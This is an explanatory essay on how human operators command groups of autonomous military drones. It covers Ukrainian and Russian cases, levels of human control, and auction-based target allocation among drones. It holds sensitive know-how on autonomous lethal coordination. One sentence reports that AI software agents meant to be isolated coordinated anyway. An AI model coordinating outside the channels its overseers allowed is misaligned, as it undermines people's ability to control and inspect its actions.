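# Human operators and groups of autonomous military machines: command, judgement and refusal

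## Background: the operator's place in the chain of command

One person remotely steers a typical armed drone, watches its camera and decides when it strikes. Several armed forces now want one person to direct many machines that divide the work among themselves. The US Department of War is developing software, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, that lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The British Army has spent eight weeks experimenting with a group of eight uncrewed aircraft, and Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory, lists more trials for 2026 and 2027.

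In such a system, an order starts with a commander, who has authority over the operation, sets its purpose and limits, and is accountable for it. The commander passes the order to an operator, who directs or supervises the machines during the mission, and the operator passes it to the machines. Two Ukrainian examples show how much can change at that last step.

### Two ways to attack with many drones

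On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, the Security Service of Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at airbases as far away as Siberia, using small explosive drones that it had smuggled into Russia on trucks. The President of Ukraine, in *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025), put the number of drones at 117, "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved". The service recounts in *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* that it gathered its best operators at a control point. The service's head told Stars and Stripes (2025) that each operator received a target and a specific plan there. Planners had already marked the weak points on each type of aircraft, such as fuel tanks and wing roots, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington.

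Software did some of the flying. The operators worked from outside Russia over Russian mobile-phone networks, which delay both the picture and the commands. An open-source autopilot kept each drone stable while it waited for the next instruction, as the Washington think tank CSIS describes in *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. CSIS thinks it likely that image recognition helped with the aim, but knows of no public confirmation that any drone struck autonomously. A statement by the security service complicates this. It holds that some drones lost their signal, flew on along a preplanned route with the help of AI, and detonated on reaching the target. The defence intelligence company Janes quotes that statement in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). (Janes also disputes the results: it counted 12 aircraft destroyed from video and satellite images, where the security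 service claims 41.)

If the statement is accurate, the attack began with "one pilot per drone", but some drones finished it without a pilot. Even those drones were heading for targets that people had picked. No public account describes the drones allocating the bombers among themselves. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) therefore treats the attack as a feat of human coordination rather than machine autonomy.

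In the second example, the group is much smaller but the drones decide more for themselves. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, sells software that links drones into a group. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes a typical mission in which an operator marks an area to attack. A reconnaissance drone maps a route to the Russian position, and two drones with explosives follow. The drones then decide which of the two will attack, and when. Most such missions use three drones. Some units have launched eight at once and tests have reached 25, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, says that the software has cut the crew for a mission from nine people to three, and that drones in a group can "exchange the targets". These are the vendor's own claims, reported in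 Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025).

The company counts more than 100,000 combat missions with its software, but drones may not have shared out targets in all of them, so the figure doesn't show how common the practice is. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence institute RUSI, holds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, and that "single operator, multi-platform" is a better name for current practice. The three-drone missions are consistent with that judgement, because they show that the method works in combat with few enough drones for one person to follow on a screen.

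The two cases differ in who matches machines to targets, and when. People did this before the attack on the airbases, whereas with Swarmer's software the machines do part of it after launch, using information the operator may not have. Fewer people are also watching. If one of the bombers at an airbase had turned out to be a civilian aircraft, the pilot of the drone attacking it, watching through its camera, could have broken off as long as the link held, and the other attacks would have gone ahead. An operator who has sent a group into an area has to notice the mistake among everything else the group is doing and know which drone to call off.

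Replacing over a hundred pilots with one operator also leaves only one person who might object to what they see.

### Command, control and mission command

Command and control are different things, though soldiers usually say them as a single term, and autonomous machines affect them differently. Command is the authority to decide what is to be done, together with responsibility for it. Control is directing and correcting how an order is carried out. Australian military doctrine, as set out in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar distinction. Under that doctrine, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to make decisions and lead. Control is narrower and concerns the carrying out of orders.

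A Spiderweb pilot had a great deal of control over the drone but almost no say in command decisions, since others had chosen the target, the day and even the part of the aircraft to hit. Swarmer's operator has less control, because nobody steers the individual drones, but chooses the area, the objective and the time, which is more like a commander's role. Automation can therefore give a fairly junior person more command responsibility while removing the means of correcting what follows.

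Armies have long used mission command, in which superiors state the purpose and limits of an operation and leave subordinates to choose the method. Hepworth and colleagues trace the idea to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago, which called it *Auftragstaktik*. They note that NATO has made it the alliance's overall philosophy of command, although member armies practise it quite differently. The central document in mission command is the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation is for, roughly how it should proceed and what the situation should look like at the end.

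A captain might be ordered to defend a bridge to stop the enemy from crossing a river before dawn. If the enemy heads for a ford instead, the captain moves the guns there without asking, because the purpose is to stop the crossing. If the people at the ford turn out to be refugees, the captain holds fire, also without asking. Mission command relies on both kinds of discretion. Commanders who trust subordinates to improvise are also trusting them to recognise when an order no longer fits.

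An operator who marks an area and lets the drones work out the rest seems to be practising mission command with machines. The comparison holds for the move from the bridge to the ford, because in Kupriienko's account, when a group loses a drone, the others take over its work or approach the target from another side. It does not hold for the refugees. In an interview that Kryzhanivska (2026) published in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, Kupriienko himself says that the system's decision-making is deliberately limited and does not come close to a human pilot's.

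### Swarms, autonomous weapons and the loop

A swarm, in the sense that matters here, is a group of machines that coordinate with one another and that people command as a group. Dstl's release has much the same definition: "groups of robots that are commanded as collaborative groups". Machines that each have their own pilot are not a swarm, however many arrive at once, so Spiderweb was not one, though RUSI calls it "swarm-like". Kupriienko's definition is stricter. Every member must know everything about every other member and be able to decide without a leader, so that no single loss can stop the group. Journalists, on the other hand, often use the word for any large drone attack. Much of the disagreement over whether swarms already exist comes down to this. (How the machines reach a joint decision is a subject of its own, and the next section takes it up.)

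The most cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the U.S. Department of Defense. *DoD Directive 3000.09, “Autonomy in Weapon Systems”* (2023) defines it as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Because the definition says "can", a weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and able to override it, provided that it doesn't need the operator to continue. The directive uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons that attack only what an operator has selected, even if they do much of the rest themselves, including tracking the target, timing the shot and homing in.

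Another vocabulary describes the person's position instead of the weapon's abilities. The Cipher Brief gives it in the usual form:

- With a **human in the loop**, the system applies force only after a person authorises that use of force.
- With a **human on the loop**, it applies force by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- With a **human out of the loop**, it applies force with nobody authorising it, watching it or able to intervene.

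Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which destroys incoming drones, is an example of the middle position. Nobody approves interceptions individually, because there would be no time to do so in a mass attack.

The two sets of terms don't match. The American definition of an autonomous weapon includes a closely supervised interceptor, though many people take the term to mean that the human is out of the loop. Being "on the loop" also means little unless the person can step in. Kupriienko says that an operator can intervene when a single drone goes wrong, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". If he is right, a person supervising a swarm can only watch it, even if they are formally "on the loop".

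### What exactly does the person approve?

The phrase "in the loop" does not specify what the person has authorised, although it sounds safe and governments and companies like to use it.

In Kupriienko's example, an operator sends ten drones into an area to find and strike tanks or electronic-warfare vehicles. The operator may approve only the mission, so that one decision covers everything the drones then find and hit. Or the drones may report what they have found, and the operator approves each vehicle as a target while the drones select which of them attacks it. Under the tightest control, the operator also approves each shot, looking at the target just before impact and able to refuse. A company could truthfully describe all three as systems in which a human authorises the use of force, even though in the first the operator has never seen what the drones will destroy.

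This reconciles reports that seem to contradict each other. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that drones arrange the order of attack by themselves, but also that Swarmer says humans approve strikes. Both can be true, depending on what counts as a "strike". *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a similar case in Sweden, where people made a decision when they drew the map the drone worked from.

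Under the American directive, an operator has selected the target if they chose a single target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not if they chose only a class of targets, such as a model of tank. An operator who orders drones to "destroy that column" has therefore selected the target, even if the drones decide which of them hits which vehicle. If the order is "destroy any tank you find in this area", the drones select the targets, and by the directive's wording the group would be an autonomous weapon system. Kupriienko's example is close to this second order, but he maintains that the drones "do not independently decide what to do" because they work within priorities set in advance. He also maintains that whoever assigns the task must make sure that no civilians are in the area.

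The American test is better for this purpose because it depends on whether a person selected the thing that was hit. Its weakness is that a column can scatter after an operator selects it, and drones that chase its parts across a town an hour later are still pursuing the selected group.

The Lieber Institute's article argues that engineers and commanders determine where a human decision will be required long before the swarm flies, when they choose how it will combine its members' readings into one action. If the design never required a person to approve targets, an investigation after something goes wrong won't find anyone who did, and by then it is too late to ask for more specific approval.

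### Tools and teammates

Military writers use the term human-machine teaming for a new arrangement in which people and machines share a task and exchange information. The standard example is the uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a piloted fighter, known as a loyal wingman or, in the US Air Force, a collaborative combat aircraft. It carries extra sensors or missiles and flies itself. The pilot tells it to search a sector or attack a target while continuing to fly the fighter. This is a heavy workload for one person, and Chinese media have shown a two-seat version of the J-20 fighter controlling uncrewed aircraft, with the weapons officer in the back seat.

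The label covers very different divisions of labour. The CEPA piece applies "human-AI teaming" to Spiderweb, where people flew the drones. In a US Navy test in September 2026, staff wrote a plan telling an uncrewed aircraft what to do and when, sent the plan to the aircraft and watched the aircraft carry it out (Ceder, 2026, *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*). The Navy calls this a step towards "collaborative autonomy", but the arrangement is nearly the opposite of mission command, in which the subordinate chooses the method.

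Hepworth and colleagues think that machines in such teams are turning from tools into teammates, and they treat robots as "partners". They argue that control requires a fairly simple machine and a steady link. When the enemy jams the link, or events move faster than a person can follow, somebody has to delegate, and armies already have a good theory of delegation. Soldiers may accept this if humans remain in charge. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where the machines gave the directions.

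But their own comparison of machines with the principles of mission command provides the best evidence for the opposing view. They rate machines as suited to accepting risk, but answer "Yes and No" for understanding, grasping the commander's intent, orders and initiative. For mutual trust they answer "No", because a commander can gain confidence in a machine's behaviour but the machine has no confidence in the commander. This is a large exception because mission command depends on trust.

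The law supports the view of the machine as a tool. In 2019 the states that are party to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed that humans must retain responsibility, because nobody can hold a machine to account. Kupriienko also takes this view when discussing blame, although he has a commercial interest in making his product sound clever. He compares sending a swarm into an area with firing a Grad rocket launcher, where the person who assigns the task is responsible for the result.

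Comparing a swarm to a rocket barrage is right about blame but misleading about behaviour. Unlike rockets, the machines in a swarm can reassign targets when one of them fails, and their behaviour can be hard to foresee when the commander commits them. A commander who orders a barrage knows roughly where it will land. The word "teammate" describes the division of work fairly well but misrepresents the obligations involved, because a human teammate, unlike the machine, can think an order wrong, say so, and later be punished or vindicated for it. In terms of responsibility, the machine is therefore an unusually unpredictable tool.

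In an ordinary unit, the people who carry out orders supply some of the judgement and most of the possible resistance to a bad order. If a group of machines that coordinates itself replaces most of those people, the remaining operator and commander have to supply both. It is unclear whether they can, given how much one person can watch and how little time there may be to object. It is also unclear what a person controls beyond the decision to send the machines, if the machines settle among themselves which of them does what.

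## How the machines divide the work among themselves

Task allocation is how a group of machines settles which machine does which job. It determines where each decision happens, and therefore whether anybody could look at it before the machines act. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military robots at a Washington think tank, distinguished four forms of coordination in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014) and set them out again in a shorter article, *Commanding the Swarm* (2015). They are, from most to least centralised, central control, hierarchical control, coordination by consensus and emergent coordination.

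### Four forms of coordination

Under central control, every machine sends what it has found to a single planner, which may be one of the drones, and the planner sends each machine its job. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, compares this to air traffic control, where one centre does all the coordination and the pilots carry out their part. The complete plan exists in one place before any machine acts on it, so a person with a screen can in principle read it and change it. However, the group needs a lot of radio traffic, and an enemy who destroys the planner can cripple the whole group. Designers can specify in advance which drone takes over, such as the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest, but it must be capable of planning.

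Hierarchical control puts squad leaders between the planner and the rest of the group. Each leader receives a job for its squad and divides it among its own drones, possibly through further layers. A person can see which squad has which job, but learns which drone was chosen only if the squad leader reports it. Orders travel shorter distances, which makes the group harder to jam, but they take longer to reach everyone as the group grows. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli therefore think this form suits small groups best.

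In coordination by consensus, no machine is in charge. The drones exchange messages until they agree on a plan, usually by voting or by holding an auction. The messages can be short, so this works over poor radio links. The exchange is too fast and too scattered for a person to follow. A person can see only the result, if a drone passes it on, and by then the other drones may already be acting on it.

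Emergent coordination needs no messages. Each drone reacts to what it sees its neighbours doing, as fish do in a shoal, or to changes that others have made in the environment, as termites do when they build. Jamming can't break up such a group because the drones have no messages to block. But the operator also has no plan to read, because even the drones store no list of who does what. The operator can only watch where the drones go and guess which of them is heading for what.

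The loss of visibility is the price of toughness. Decentralised groups have no single point of failure, as Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, points out, but each machine decides on the basis of what it knows locally. A drone may choose sensibly given its own camera and still choose badly given what a drone two streets away can see. Central control is easier to plan in advance and easier to break. (Many roboticists would not call a centrally controlled group a swarm at all, though people who write about policy usually do.)

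Scharre supports decentralising with a comparison to D-Day, when the Allied airdrop over Normandy scattered paratroopers far from where they should have landed. This wrecked the plan, but it also meant the Germans faced small groups of soldiers everywhere, with no centre to attack. In Scharre's telling, the paratroopers needed only simple guidance, which was to run towards the gunfire and shoot anyone who wasn't dressed like them. The comparison works for resilience but less well for judgement, because the paratroopers knew without being told that the guidance didn't mean civilians, and a machine given the same rule would lack that understanding.

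Real systems can mix the forms. Drones might share what they see by consensus while a single leader sets the route, or a person might make the strategic choices while the drones handle spacing by reacting to one another. It is therefore more useful to ask where a particular decision is made than whether the whole swarm is centralised.

### An auction among three drones

Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* (2017) shows why a group of aircraft might use an auction to assign targets. In a competition between the US service academies, student teams could have their aircraft use a tactic called "Greedy Shooter", in which each aircraft pursues the nearest enemy. Several aircraft can end up chasing the same enemy, and in simulation the tactic succeeded half the time. Charles Pippin, a Georgia Tech researcher, developed an alternative in which the aircraft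 negotiate who takes which target, with no leader.

In a small example of such a negotiation, three drones, D1, D2 and D3, have to attack three targets, T1, T2 and T3. Each drone carries enough bombs to attack more than once. It bids the number of minutes it would need for each target, and the lowest bid wins.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D1** | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| **D2** | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| **D3** | 6 | 5 | 4 |

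The lowest of the nine bids is D1's two minutes for T1, so D1 gets T1. The lowest remaining bid for the other two targets is D3's four minutes for T3, so D3 gets T3. That leaves T2 for D2, at six minutes. The flights total 12 minutes, and the last attack comes at minute 6.

This is not the best plan. If D1 takes T2 and D2 takes T1, the total falls to 10 minutes and the last attack comes at minute 4. D1 flies one minute longer than before, but D2 saves three. The auction did not produce this plan because it gave D1 the most attractive job straight away, without accounting for the extra time D2 would then have to fly.

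A person looking at three drones on a map might spot the better plan, but ten drones can be paired with ten targets in more than 3.6 million ways. A computer that has all the bids can still find the best pairing quickly, at least when each drone takes only one target. In a decentralised group, however, there may be no machine that has all the bids, and collecting them takes radio traffic and time that the group may not have. Designers accept a somewhat worse plan because the drones can work it out by themselves.

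### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

The auction above needs an auctioneer to collect the bids and announce the winners. The consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How published in 2009, works without one and lets each machine take on several jobs in a row. It alternates between two phases.

In the first phase, each drone independently builds an ordered list of jobs, called a bundle, by repeatedly adding the job that would most increase its own score given the jobs already on the list. It may add a job only if its bid beats the best bid it has received so far. In the second phase, neighbouring drones exchange their records of which drone is winning each job, at what bid, and how recent that information is. A drone that receives a better bid for one of its jobs drops that job. It also drops every job it added afterwards, because it calculated those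 later bids for a route that included the lost job. It then rebuilds its list, and the two phases repeat until the lists stop changing.

In the example, D1 and D2 would each start with T1, since it is the quickest target for each. When D2 receives D1's bid of two minutes, which beats its own bid of three, it drops T1 and whatever it had planned to do next, then starts again.

If messages get through, and if having more jobs on its list never makes an extra job more valuable to a drone, the method is proven to assign no job twice and to achieve a total score at least half that of the best possible plan. Under these conditions, it also produces the same allocation as an auctioneer who always takes the best remaining bid. With one job per drone, that allocation is the 12-minute plan.

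Supervising the drones is awkward until their lists settle. T1 is briefly assigned to both D1 and D2, and a screen displaying D2's list would show an attack that will never happen. If the group splits into two halves that can't communicate, each half can reach a consistent agreement and send a drone to the same target. Designers can make the drones wait until they all agree before showing the operator anything, but waiting gives up some of the speed that made the auction attractive.

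### When the group loses a drone

Suppose an operator approves the 12-minute plan line by line, including the line "D3 strikes T3". Just after launch, the enemy shoots down D3, and the surviving drones auction T3 again. For simplicity, assume the bids are unchanged, at seven minutes for D1 and eight for D2. (In practice, D1 would calculate a new bid from T1's position.) D1 wins and takes T3 after T1, so the attack on T3 comes at minute 9 instead of minute 4.

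Taken literally, the approval doesn't cover a strike by D1, because it named D3. One could answer that the operator approved the destruction of T3 and didn't care which drone did it. Whether that reading is fair depends on what the operator was relying on. If T3 is a tank in an empty field, nothing important has changed, but if it is a lorry on a road, a bus can pull up beside it in five minutes. D1 may also carry a bigger bomb than D3 or come in over a row of houses, and the operator may have accepted the original plan because D3 had a smaller bomb and a route that avoided the houses.

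None of these considerations enters the auction, because the drones bid only minutes. Designers could add some of them to the bids, for instance by charging a drone extra for a larger warhead. Or the approval could carry its own limits, such as "T3, before minute 6, with the small bomb". D1's attack at minute 9 would then fall outside the approval, and the drones would have to ask again. This seems the better solution, since it lets the drones swap jobs freely when the swap makes no difference to the person's reasons. It does require the person to know those reasons in advance and write them down. (Who is responsible for a reassigned strike when nobody asks again is a separate problem.)

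So far the drones have auctioned only the target that D3 left behind, but they might instead reassign all three targets. If they do this to finish as early as possible, D1 attacks T1 and then T2 while D2 attacks T3, and the last attack comes at minute 8. That cancels another line of the approved plan, "D2 strikes T2", although D2 is undamaged and T2 hasn't moved. If they minimise total flying instead, D1 attacks all three targets in 12 minutes and D2 does nothing. An engineer's choice between those two aims, perhaps made years earlier, therefore determines which drones carry out the attacks the operator approved.

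### Flocking and emergence

In 1987 Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics programmer, gave simulated birds three rules: avoid crowding your neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay close to the group. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes how 1,000 simulated birds following such rules form something like a flock, even though no rule specifies a flock. Researchers call this emergence, meaning that the group's behaviour comes from its members' interactions and nobody could find it by inspecting one member.

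Reynolds's rules hold a formation together but don't divide the work. For that, drones need to react to something besides one another. Scharre suggests simulated "pheromones" that make targets attractive and threats repellent. Drones that are drawn to targets but keep their distance from neighbours will tend to spread out over the targets, dividing the work through their movement.

Predicting how such a group will behave is hard even for someone who knows every rule. Each drone's move changes what its neighbours see, and their responses change what the first drone sees a moment later. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) gives the general explanation from complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. When the parts act at the same time and the effects of their interactions are not proportional to the causes, nobody can simply project the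 system's future behaviour from its past.

Even the three-drone auction, which is far simpler than a flock, has a little of this. Suppose that a headwind slows D1 on its way to T1, so that it bids four minutes for T1 instead of two, and the other bids stay the same. The lowest bids are now D1's three minutes for T2 and D2's three minutes for T1, followed by D3's four minutes for T3. The auction therefore produces the 10-minute plan that it missed before. Slowing one drone has made the group finish sooner and has changed the targets of two drones, one of which had no headwind. Somebody who tested D1 alone would have predicted only that the headwind would cause a delay.

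Ekelhof and Persi Paoli conclude that there seems to be no general method for getting from individual rules to group behaviour. Some prediction is still possible, just as an observer can say that a flock of birds will probably stay together without knowing where each bird will be in a minute. Hälterlein reports a similar view among complexity scientists, who hold that apparent chaos has an underlying order governed by probabilistic laws. Engineers can run a simulation thousands of times to learn how often a group of drones covers an area or leaves a gap.

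A commander needs to know what the drones will hit and who will be nearby, and can't learn this from an average, such as 90 per cent of targets destroyed. The enemy will also look for situations that the simulations left out. Hälterlein argues that a robot swarm modelled on natural swarms inherits their risks along with their advantages. It is hard to see how designers could keep the swarm's ability to improvise while preventing every unwanted improvisation.

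Some coordination isn't designed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that software agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated. This finding applies only partly to weapons. A drone that runs an auction sends a few kinds of message over a radio that its designers chose, and has no general ability to look for other ways of communicating. That difference shrinks if developers hand the planning to general-purpose AI agents. In both cases, cutting the intended links between machines doesn't prove that they act independently, and drones that can see each other have a way to communicate even with their radios off.

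### What the Perdix test demonstrated

The best-known test of a drone swarm took place at China Lake, California, in October 2016. Three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones, small aircraft originally designed by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The US Department of Defense said the drones had shown collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", meaning that the group adjusts when it loses a member. William Roper, who ran the office responsible, called the drones "a collective organism" that shared one distributed brain and had no leader. According to NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, the test was more than three times as large as any other known event of its kind.

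The announcement states that the test confirmed the reliability of a design made from commercial parts when a fighter ejects it at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius, which is impressive for a cheap drone. It does not report what the drones decided, what alternatives they had, or how often they chose well. Because the mission was surveillance, the test also showed nothing about how a group shares out targets for attack. The test is good evidence that a hundred small drones can survive such a launch and fly as a group, but weak evidence that they can use anything like the auctions described above.

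The test changed what people had to plan. Officials first asked for a flight plan for each drone, as they would for any aircraft. The drones worked out their own paths in flight, so no such plans existed, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that the planners had to learn to ask instead for a "box", a block of airspace within which the drones could operate freely. Air & Space Magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video* describes a similar human role, in which a person picks a play from a playbook, as a sports coach might, and the drones work out how to run it and adapt to losses without further input.

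A box is a sensible way to handle emergence, because a person can set limits on behaviour that they cannot predict. How well it protects people depends on what is inside. The box protected everyone at China Lake, where the drones flew over a desert test range and their exact paths hardly mattered. If the box contains a town and the drones carry explosives, it protects only the people outside it.

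### The V2U and its colours

Russia's V2U drones, which destroy themselves when they attack, use a simple method to divide targets. Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, the colour sets the drone's place in the order of attack. A red drone might take the highest-priority target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red one's target.

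Here, people fix the order before launch, and the drones keep to it by watching each other, without exchanging bids or messages. In Scharre's terms, this is closest to emergent coordination, with a ranking added. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missiles do something comparable when an aircraft fires several at once. The first missile takes the most important target and the second takes the next. Brimstone has been in service for more than 20 years, so weapons were sharing out targets long before drone swarms became a concern.

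A known weakness of the V2U's method is that a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up in the order of attack, and the drones behind it then follow. Smoke between the red drone and the orange one could therefore disrupt the order for the whole group, even though every drone's software was working as intended and nobody watching a single drone's camera would see anything wrong.

Most of what outsiders know about V2U groups in combat comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist who has examined recovered drones. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relays his report that seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region in May 2025. According to Beskrestnov, the drones apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, then formed a circle,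 using their colours to recognise one another and stay in formation, before diving.

If this is right, it is one of the clearest cases of machines coordinating an attack on targets that no person had picked individually. But it is an inference by outside observers. Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the drone's electronics and its ability to search for targets, but did not address whether it swarms. Long War Journal adds that even if the victims were civilians, the cause could be poor recognition or a deliberate instruction to target civilian vehicles, since soldiers on both sides use such vehicles. These explanations have very different implications for the people involved, and the wreckage alone may not show which is correct.

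Accounts of the V2U's links also conflict. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat, partly because Ukrainian technicians found that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. But Ukrainian intelligence described a V2U that a pilot could fly by hand, with a mobile-phone router and a Ukrainian SIM card. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* later reported that Beskrestnov had found a modem for a mesh network, in which machines relay messages to one another. Russia has altered the design over time, so all three accounts may be accurate for different batches. If so, it would be wrong to generalize that nobody could have intervened or that V2Us coordinate only by sight.

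Newer reports give more evidence of target selection but none of coordination. According to Gwara Media (2026), Beskrestnov told Ukrainian media that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. He said an operator can give an AI-driven drone a direction and a picture of a warehouse, and tell it to attack the first warehouse it detects. This doesn't require coordination, because each drone can do it without any information about the others.

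### What companies claim and what anyone has seen

The American company Auterion already markets software that can reassign a lost drone's target, as in the D3 example. Lorenz Meier, who runs the company, says that the software, Nemyx, lets drones attack targets in order of priority, and that another drone automatically takes over when one is lost. In January 2026 the US Department of War released a video in which several small drones using Nemyx hit targets in quick succession. The Straits Times article says only that the capability "may already be in use in Ukraine".

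The video is consistent with Meier's description, but it would look much the same if someone had assigned each drone its target beforehand. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show that looked highly coordinated, but an external computer commanded each drone and none made its own decisions. To show that drones reallocate targets, demonstrators would have to remove one mid-mission without warning the others, then show from the records which drone took over its target and why.

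Conditions matter as much as the task. Verbruggen found in 2019 that the few outdoor demonstrations of swarms assumed good communications and simplified either the surroundings or the swarm. She expected operational military swarms to be decades away, which now looks too cautious given the small groups that Ukrainian units fly with Swarmer's software. But her point about conditions still holds, because an auction needs reliable messages between drones and jammers attack those messages. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mainly because mesh networks are hard to extend to larger groups.

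In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt presented Grom, a large combat drone that was supposed to direct up to ten smaller ones. If the group suffered losses, it was supposed to pass on leadership and redistribute tasks. Grom was still in development by 2024. The CSIS report on Russian drones found no public evidence that Kronshtadt's swarming had reached the field, and Ukrainian soldiers whom the researchers asked could not confirm any use of it. The researchers point out that Russia readily sends unfinished systems into combat, so the lack of evidence probably means that this one never got beyond the concept.

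Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, makes a more modest claim for a system called Pasika. It says the drones find their own way to an area, circle there and communicate with each other by radio until the operator tells them to strike targets that the operator has identified. The drones thus take over the flying and waiting, which is most of the labour. A Ukrainian operator with the call sign Samosud credits Pasika with stopping massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for drones flown one at a time. His account suggests that much of the military benefit of coordination is available without letting the drones choose what to hit.

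## Giving orders to a group, and how many machines one person can supervise

A pilot can continuously correct one drone but not thirty at once, so an order to a group has to leave most of the details to the machines. How much it leaves depends on the form of the order. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) lists the usual forms in robotics: broadcasting a command to every machine, selecting a subgroup, tuning the group's parameters and steering designated leaders. Other systems let the operator mark areas on a map, call up a stored manoeuvre or state a goal.

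To compare these, suppose an operator has twelve camera drones and wants to find a jamming vehicle hidden in a village with a school.

### Leaders, settings and zones

The method closest to ordinary piloting is to steer one drone and let the others follow it. The operator sets the leader's route, and the followers work out their own spacing and how to get round obstacles. This is easy to learn, but the followers repeat any mistake the operator makes with the leader. The operator also can't send one follower to look behind a barn without making it a leader too. If the enemy shoots down the leader and no other drone takes over, the operator can no longer steer the group.

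An operator can instead change the group's settings. Craig Reynolds's flocking rules, for instance, need a preferred distance between neighbours. Raising it from 20 metres to 60 spreads the drones over more of the village, and they find their own positions. One short message reaches every drone, so this takes no more effort with 1,200 drones than with twelve. But the operator has to translate a goal for the village into numerical settings for the drones. To get a closer look at the streets, the operator could reduce the drones' speed, height or spacing, and each change has side effects. Group behaviour is hard to predict from individual rules, so the operator may need several attempts.

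Marking areas on a map is more natural. The operator draws a boundary around the village and a no-go zone over the school. These set where the drones may fly, and the drones divide the streets among themselves and choose the order in which to search them. A boundary is also easy to explain to a commander beforehand and to check against the flight records afterwards.

However, a no-go zone restricts only where drones can go, so an armed drone just outside it could still fire into it unless the rule covers weapons too. The zone also works only if each drone knows its own position. If the enemy interferes with satellite navigation, a drone may fly over the school while its software places it two streets away.

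All these methods assume that the operator can reach the machines. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* points out that this assumption fails for groups of animals, which nobody can program. An operator similarly cannot reach a jammed drone while the jamming lasts, though the drone may still be carrying out the last order it received.

### Plays and stated goals

A play is a stored procedure for which the operator supplies a few details. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested plays in a programme called OFFSET, in which teams sent mixed groups of small drones and ground robots into mock towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the system one team built. The operator could, for example, choose "surveil" and point at a building. Central software then picked nearby robots with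 the right cameras, and each robot planned its own route. Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said the operator "can make minor adjustments" to a play (quoted in engineers.scot, 2024).

In the village, the operator would specify which buildings to look at, but not which drones should do it. The operator could also choose particular drones, but that takes longer.

The OFFSET team strung plays together into mission plans before each exercise. Some parts of a plan began only when the operator judged that conditions were right and gave a signal. One operator found that running a plan took little work, but that the system had no real way to change it when new threats appeared. The operators dealt with surprises by calling separate plays. Plays in general have this limit, since a play works best when the situation resembles the one its author had in mind.

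Stating a goal leaves the most decisions to the machines. In *HECTOR*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) express missions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "eventually visit region A and then always avoid region B". Their software breaks the mission into tasks and forms teams of robots to carry them out. Each team then divides up the smaller jobs it finds on arrival. Once the fleet is moving, the operator can add a mission, cancel an unfinished one, change its deadline or priority, or manually assign particular robots to it. In one simulation, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 smaller jobs. An operator assigning each job personally would have had to make fifteen times as many decisions as one assigning only the tasks.

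A formula in temporal logic has an exact meaning, but it may not be the one the operator intended. For example, the order "eventually visit region A" sets no deadline, so a fleet that goes there next week has obeyed it.

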